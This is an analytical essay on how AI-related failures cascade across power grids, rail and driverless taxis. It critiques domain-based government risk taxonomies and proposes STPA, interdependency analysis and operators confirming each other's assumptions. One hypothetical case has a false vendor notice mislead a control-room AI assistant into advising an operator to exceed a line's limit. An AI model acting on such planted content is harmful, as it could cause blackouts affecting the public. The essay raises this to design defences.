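False alarms cause much less disruption when an AI system reports to engineers instead of stopping trains itself. Antena 3's *Inteligența Artificială a confundat un șarpe care traversa o cale ferată* describes how a track-inspection system on a British train mistook a snake for a rail defect in July 2026, with no reported disruption. Earlier that year, similar equipment found a minor fault near Retford, which engineers repaired overnight without delaying any trains. These systems use cameras on the trains, so a stranger can't mislead them by posting a picture online.

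People can also mislead software by faking behaviour. Waniek and colleagues describe how a person walking along a road with many phones running Google Maps can make the software report a traffic jam and send drivers elsewhere. Any AI that uses the same data to control traffic signals would make the same mistake.

AI that forecasts electricity demand relies on people making mostly separate decisions. Suppose that each of 10,000 homes typically differs from its forecast by 1 kilowatt, some up and some down. If the differences are independent, they largely cancel out, and the total is typically wrong by

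1 × √10,000 = 100 kilowatts

If a message advertising a false discount leads 300 of those homes to switch on 7-kilowatt chargers at the same time, demand rises by 2,100 kilowatts. The forecaster could miss this despite an excellent ten-year record, because its training data never included a message that caused many homes to charge at once.

Feeding social media into the forecaster might reveal the false offer in time. But anyone could then raise the forecast by posting about a discount, even if no household changed its plans, and the operator might pay for power it did not need. A network company could instead check popular offers against energy suppliers' lists of real discounts and warn customers about the false ones. Raman and colleagues point out that an attacker with enough phone numbers could send the message only minutes before the peak. A warning would then come too late, and the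 street would depend on the spare capacity in its lines.

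## What the cases share, and where the three domains fail

Five of the cases contain a failure. Three of these happened, and researchers imagined or simulated the other two.

| Case | Where the cause arose | How it spread | Harm | Who had a duty to prevent it | British domain | Claim that would have covered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi plant, 2017 | Intruders in the plant's networks | From workstations to the safety controllers | Over a week of lost production | The plant's owner | Digital by method, physical by possible result | No intruder can disable control and protection together |
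| Control-room assistant (hypothetical) | A false vendor notice | From the assistant to the operator, then from line to line | A blackout | The grid company, and the vendor by contract | Digital and physical | No single false document leads the assistant to recommend exceeding a line's limit |
| San Francisco, 2025 | A fire at a substation | Dark signals, then a backlog of requests from cars | A late ambulance, obstructed fire crews | PG&E for the substation, Waymo for its cars, nobody for the two together | Physical, if any | Emergency vehicles get through however many cars stop |
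| Lancaster, 2025 | A forged picture | Social media, then Network Rail's staff | 32 delayed trains | The forger; Network Rail only for its response | Political | Staff can establish the state of any bridge within 30 minutes |
| False discount (simulated) | A fake text message | Forwarded messages, then cars charging together | Streets without power | The sender; the network company only for its lines | Political by method, physical by result | No street loses power if 5 per cent of its homes start charging a car at once |

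Apart from the attackers and forgers, almost everyone in the table acted sensibly. Network Rail's staff stopped trains after a report of a broken bridge, the grid operator followed advice that resembled normal procedure, and the households in the simulation took what looked like a bargain. The machines also mostly worked as intended. Waymo's cars waited in uncertain situations, and the Saudi controllers left the plant in a safe state. The harm came from how these actions combined with one another or with someone's deception.

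The organisation that the failure reached could support most of the claims in the last column by itself. Network Rail cannot prevent forgeries, but it can measure how quickly it inspects a bridge. San Francisco is the exception, because neither PG&E nor Waymo could by itself support the claim about emergency vehicles.

Governments that treat AI risks separately by domain assume that every risk fits a domain, that each fits only one, that risks assessed separately can be added up, and that every domain has an owner who can act.

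### Does every risk fit a domain?

The San Francisco blackout is the hardest case for this premise. An official could file it under physical risks because cars blocked the streets. But the British annex covers generative AI, which may not include the cars' driving software, and the fire had nothing to do with AI. An official who saw "driverless cars" under physical risks would probably think of crashes, and Waymo's crash record looks good. The ambulance was late largely because there were too few people to help all the cars that needed it.

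Officials wrote of "at least three" domains in the annex, so a risk that fits none of them does not prove the annex wrong. The same wording means nobody can use the list to check that nothing is missing. Officials could stretch the headings until every risk fits, but then they would learn very little from a heading. "Physical", for example, would cover a collision, a flooded road and a shortage of remote staff, which need quite different remedies.

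### One text message, three departments

The false discount is a counterexample to the premise that each risk fits only one domain. The message travels by phone, deceives a large part of the population and overloads power lines, so it is digital, political and physical. Suppose its expected cost is £2 million a year and three departments each keep a list of risks. If all three include it, the government's total is £4 million too high. If each leaves it to the others, the total is £2 million too low and nobody works on the problem.

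The UK government described its domains as overlapping and used them to rank risks, not to design power lines. Overlap causes fewer problems in a ranking than in a budget, because one department may pay for warnings about false offers while another regulates spending on spare capacity in the lines. Officials could give a risk several labels and one lead department, but that department would still need someone who understood both text-message fraud and electricity networks.

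### Adding up risks that cause one another

The UK government wrote in the annex that "the aggregate risk is significant," but gave no method for adding up the risks. Simple addition works only when the risks are largely independent.

Suppose a city's energy officials expect a large blackout in one year out of ten and think it would delay 5 ambulances. Its transport officials expect driverless cars to stall all over the city in one year out of ten, which would also delay 5. Adding the two gives

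0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1 delayed ambulance a year

If the two events are unrelated, they will almost never happen on the same evening, and this total is about right. But if blackouts cause the stalls, the two always come together. Stalled cars then block the detours around the dark junctions, and the combination might delay 40 ambulances:

0.1 × 40 = 4 delayed ambulances a year

An article in World Security Report calls interdependencies between infrastructures a "risk multiplier". In this invented example the multiplier is four.

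The defence that the annex only ranks risks is weaker here, because a government can get the order wrong as well as the total. Suppose hoax emergency calls delay 2 ambulances a year. They rank above the blackout and the stall if officials assess those separately, at 0.5 each, but well below them if officials assess the two together.

Even a single company finds such sums difficult. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe how Waymo decides whether to release new driving software. They write that nobody can currently calculate one total for such varied sources of harm, so senior staff use their judgement to weigh twelve criteria together. That seems reasonable for a company whose senior staff see all twelve, but in the invented city the energy and transport officials each see only half the problem.

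### Who can act?

The state had most of the power over robotaxis in San Francisco, although the city had much of the information. Before state regulators approved the commercial service in August 2023, city officials had raised concerns about robotaxis making abrupt stops, according to Fortune. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* describes local officials as often among the best informed and "least empowered" people in the field. He also recalls that in late 2024 a now-defunct advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation recommended planning for emergencies.

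On the evening of the blackout, the mayor called Waymo's chief executive and asked her to take the cars off the road. Axios quotes him as saying the company complied. This worked, but such a request depends on the company's willingness to cooperate. The state's Public Utilities Commission later confirmed it was reviewing the incidents (Goytia (2025), in *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*).

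A disaster in Texas is an even harder test, although it involved no AI as far as published summaries show. *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks* describes how a winter storm in February 2021 disrupted natural gas production. Gas-fired power stations failed next, followed by the wider grid, the water supply and the petrochemical industry. People died, yet "no single system operator was responsible". All of these failures would count as physical, so the cascade stayed within one British domain, and redrawing the domains would not have made anyone responsible for the whole cascade.

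### What a taxonomy needs

To rank risks usefully, a government needs headings broad enough to cover most of the large risks, and estimates that allow for the strongest links between them. A risk can fit under more than one heading, and a heading does not need an owner. The annex names no owners. Officials and companies assume that each risk fits only one heading and each heading has an owner when they turn the headings into departments, budgets or emergency procedures.

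The premise about addition comes partly from the annex, which describes the aggregate risk as "significant". That word is vague enough to be true under almost any method of adding risks, but it gives little guidance on how much to spend.

Classification has to meet more requirements in European law than in the British ranking, because the European high-risk class triggers duties. Suppliers need a clear boundary for the class, and each duty needs a named holder. The American guidelines of 2024 do not require classes that do not overlap, but a company needs such classes if it writes one emergency procedure for attacks and another for faults.

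### Safety cases have blind spots too

An assurance case usually covers only the operator's own system. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains that Waymo's case covers the whole taxi service, including remote assistance and dispatching. The case could hardly cover PG&E's substations as well. Safety experts who did not develop the methods under review write Waymo's case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. These are good precautions against confirmation bias, but people inside a taxi company are unlikely to know how many traffic signals depend on one substation.

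Waymo also divides its hazards into layers, which can cause the same trouble as the British domains. One of its twelve criteria, "Impeded Progress", sets target rates for improper stops, cars that staff have to retrieve, and delays to other vehicles. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues assign it to the behavioural layer, while remote assistance belongs to the operational layer. During the blackout, the cars stayed stopped for longer because remote staff were slow to answer, so the problem involved both layers. Waymo may have considered mass outages under another criterion, on system safety, which spans all the layers. Their paper describes that criterion only in general terms and leaves out targets, so it does not show whether Waymo did.

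Like crash statistics, rates of stops can hide a bad evening. Suppose one fleet makes 100 long stops a day for 30 days, and another makes 50 a day for 29 days and 1,550 on the thirtieth. Both make 3,000 stops in the month, so if they drive the same distance they have the same rate, but only the second fleet closes a district. A limit on simultaneous stops in one area would distinguish between them. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues adjust their targets to the size of the planned deployment and describe separate reviews of incident readiness, so the company could add such a limit to its existing process.

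Some effects arise from several sites together, even when each safety case is correct about its own site. This can happen if 200 water works install the same faulty update, or if two neighbouring grid companies rely on each other while using the same model. Nobody has the job of writing a safety argument that covers all the sites.

Confidentiality makes this harder. A company has good reasons to keep parts of its safety case from competitors and attackers, but its neighbours then cannot check those parts for wrong assumptions. One safety case for a whole city would not solve the problem either. It would be far longer than the 500-page cases that reviewers of air traffic systems already struggle with, and no single organisation could keep it up to date.

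### Four kinds of interdependency

Engineers were studying the links between infrastructures long before today's AI systems. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, distinguish four kinds of interdependency. A Penn State World Campus course page reproduces their definitions, which fit the San Francisco blackout as follows.

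| Kind | Definition | In San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | One system needs a material output of another | Traffic signals need electricity |
| Cyber | A system needs information that a network transmits | An unsure car needs advice from remote staff |
| Geographic | A local event can disrupt several systems because they are close together | One dark district contains signals, cars and a depot |
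| Logical | Any other link, often through human decisions | Passengers who lose their train may order a taxi |

The last example is plausible because, as Axios reports, the city's light rail and the regional BART trains also had to reduce service.

Petit and Lewis (2015) also quote the same work's distinction between a dependency, which runs one way, and an interdependency, which runs both ways. Waymo's cars depended on the grid, but the grid also depended on the cars staying out of the way. According to SFCTA, stalled cars delayed firefighters heading to fires including the one at the substation. A planner who considered only the blackout's effect on taxis would miss this second dependency.

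Rinaldi and colleagues illustrate a logical link with cheap petrol, which can send holidaymakers onto the roads and cause congestion. The false electricity discount works in almost the same way, except that the advertised price is false. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, say analysts rarely include logical links and often put them in a catch-all category called "human factors". They cite a later taxonomy that adds societal links, in which an infrastructure event affects public opinion, confidence or fear. At Lancaster the direction was reversed, and a false public belief affected the railway.

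The four kinds of link overlap, as their inventors admit, but this does little harm because analysts use them to prompt a search for links, and a link can fit more than one kind. A team that checks each neighbour for all four kinds may still miss a shared AI model, which affects two grid companies even if neither needs anything from the other. A shared model resembles a geographic link, except that the companies need not be in the same place. Thapa and colleagues similarly warn that common models and synchronised automation can spread a failure along paths that purely physical maps do not show.

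### STPA: unsafe actions by people and machines

Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards that arise between people and machines. Analysts treat a system as a hierarchy of controllers, each of which acts on something below it and receives feedback. The controllers can be software, workers, managers or regulators. Accidents happen when this control fails to keep the system within safe limits, which can occur even if no component breaks.

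The team first decides which losses to prevent, such as a death because an ambulance was late. Then it draws the controllers, their actions and their feedback. Next it looks for unsafe control actions. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes checking whether each action could cause a hazard if the controller omits it, gets it wrong, mistimes it, performs it out of order, continues it too long or stops it too soon. Finally, the team works out why each unsafe action might occur and changes the controls.

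For the blackout, a team might list these unsafe actions:

- Remote staff tell a car too late that it may cross a dark junction.
- A car waits too long in a traffic lane.
- Waymo's managers suspend the service too late.
- Dispatchers cannot tell Waymo which car is blocking an ambulance, because they are on hold.

The hotline is a feedback path in this analysis, and a surge of requests slows it when managers need it most. A study of crashes would give it much less attention. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out more generally that a loss can follow even when every part of a control loop works properly.

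The same method leads to requirements. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the danger that people lose control of advanced AI. One of its constraints is that safeguards and oversight must always match the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If they fall behind, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. A taxi company could adapt this constraint by adding remote staff or withdrawing cars when a dark district has more cars than the staff can handle.

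STPA takes a lot of expert labour, and its users mostly apply it to severe losses in fields such as aviation. It also leaves analysts to choose which systems the diagram includes. If Waymo's team draws only Waymo, the power company appears as an arrow from outside, and the team still has to guess how many traffic signals can go dark at the same time.

### Cause, path and harm in separate fields

A government could avoid some arguments about headings by recording each risk's cause, how it spreads, and the harm it does in separate fields. The existing schemes could then supply labels for different fields. For example, the American classes describe causes, while the British domains sometimes describe a method and sometimes a result.

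The path field can show where one safeguard would stop several causes.

| Cause | Path | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker falsifies a vendor notice | The assistant misstates a line's limit; a hurried operator accepts it | Overloaded lines, then a blackout |
| Nobody replaces an outdated manual | The same | The same |
| A vendor's update misreads correct notices | The same | The same |

A grid company might assign these causes to its security staff, its records office and its purchasing department. All three would benefit from a screen that compares the assistant's figure with the limit in the network model, and from a rule that lets the operator immediately undo a recent switching action. The operator can use both safeguards without knowing the cause.

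The five dimensions that Thapa and colleagues propose come close to such a record, although harm appears only as a consequence listed beside each one. The dimensions also usefully include who has the authority and capacity to stop the failure, which could be a fourth field in a record of cause, path and harm.

The path takes the most work to fill in, because someone has to find out what happens after the assistant gives its advice. A useful entry names each step so that an engineer can test whether it is possible, but a clerk could easily write only "cascade".

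### A power company and a taxi fleet compare assumptions

Operators could also check each other's boundary assumptions. If one company's safety case depends on something another company controls, it would ask that company to confirm the assumption. The reply would state a limit, a date and what would change the limit. A refusal or a failure to reply would count as a defeater until somebody resolves it.

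Suppose a taxi company has tested its driverless cars and remote staff in small outages. Its safety case assumes that a power failure will darken at most 40 junctions. With 40 dark junctions, the cars send 10 requests a minute, or 0.25 per junction, and staff can clear 40 requests a minute. The company seems to have four times the capacity it needs.

The power company replies that losing its largest substation would darken 300 junctions. If requests rise in proportion,

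requests per minute = 300 × 0.25 = 75

The backlog grows by 35 cars a minute and reaches 350 after ten minutes. The remote staff can keep up with at most 160 dark junctions. The taxi company could have discovered this months earlier by asking the right person one question.

The power company has assumptions of its own, and both companies depend on a mobile phone network.

| Assumption | Whose case relies on it | Who must confirm it | Reply | What changes |
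|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outage darkens at most 40 junctions | Taxi company | Power company | No, up to 300 | The cars handle more junctions without advice, and leave large outage areas |
| Outage maps arrive within five minutes | Taxi company | Power company | Yes, by automatic message | The two companies test the message every month |
| Repair crews reach any substation within 30 minutes | Power company | Taxi company and city | Not if stalled cars fill the nearby streets | The cars keep away from those streets during outages |
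| Depots stop charging cars within ten minutes of a request | Power company | Taxi company | Yes, except when cars are returning from an outage | The companies agree on a minimum supply |
| The phone network works for four hours without mains power | Both | Phone company | Some masts last only two | Cars learn to park safely without a connection |

Halving the number of requests per junction would reduce the load to 37.5 a minute. This is only just below the limit of 40, so the taxi company also plans to withdraw its cars whenever the map shows more than 100 dark junctions.

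The assumption about repair crews reveals a loop in which an outage stalls the cars, the stalled cars delay the crews, and the delay prolongs the outage. Each company could have a plausible safety case and still miss this. The phone masts are part of another loop, because they need electricity and the power company needs telephones to restore it. After the San Francisco blackout, Smith noted that cars without any wireless connection could receive no remote help.

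Each company discloses one assumption and receives one answer, without having to show the other its whole safety case. This should ease the worry about secrets. The power company might still refuse to name its most important substation, but it could give the number of junctions without the location.

If each of 20 operators questioned the other 19, there would be 380 sets of questions, which could become a burden. It would be easier for each operator to publish one standard statement of its worst credible failure, with the area affected, the duration and the warning it can give. That would reduce the work to 20 statements, although operators would still need to ask each other directly about unusual dependencies. Lawyers may object that a statement creates liability if it turns out to be wrong. A regulator could require the statements and protect companies that give them honestly.

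*Assuring Safety and Security* (Johnson, 2020), a doctoral thesis from York, proposes something similar inside one organisation. Safety and security specialists keep their own methods but exchange information at agreed "synchronisation points". The barriers Johnson identifies are unclear responsibilities, poor processes for accepting risk and a lack of supporting law. All of these would probably be harder for two separate companies to overcome, since they have no common manager.

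Comparing assumptions can only correct those that somebody has written down. If the taxi company never noticed that its cars rely on working signals, it would not ask about them. The four kinds of interdependency could help it list its assumptions, and an STPA diagram could help it notice missing feedback. The companies would also miss a shared supplier unless they question their suppliers too.

### Do these methods find hazards that others miss?

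The claim that STPA finds more hazards than older reliability methods is supported more by argument than by evidence. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes STPA as capable of revealing hazards that would otherwise remain undetected, and says people often regard it as covering everything the older methods cover and more. A method that examines interactions should find more of the hazards that arise from them than one that looks for broken parts. This is a good reason to expect STPA to find more hazards, but it doesn't show how many it has found.

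*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that a safety case cannot provide high assurance unless its writers looked for hazards systematically. This argument supports using some systematic method, but it does not show that STPA is better than a Hazop with security guidewords, which also considers people, attackers and faults.

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with other safety analysis methods for safety-critical software. Its results may not carry over to a hazard that arises between two companies, where the main difficulty is that each team has only some of the facts.

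Johnson's partial evaluation, based on case studies, found "some utility" in modelling links between safety and security and in finding organisational gaps. Petit and Lewis reported in 2016 that most tools for the four kinds of interdependency worked in isolation from one another, and that logical links and escalating failures remained hard to understand. No published trial seems to have compared records of cause, path and harm, or boundary assumptions that neighbours must confirm, with the alternatives.

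Hindsight may make all of these methods look better than they are, because it is easy to draw a diagram that includes the San Francisco backlog once the backlog is known. A fairer test would give several teams the same description of an infrastructure system whose later failure they had not heard about. Some teams would use STPA, some a Hazop and some the four kinds of interdependency, while others would compare assumptions with a team playing the neighbour. Researchers would count the real hazards and false alarms each team reported, and the hours it worked.

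An operator can try the method that takes the least effort without waiting for such a trial. A power company and one large customer could exchange their ten most important assumptions about each other in an afternoon and count how many the other side refuses to confirm.
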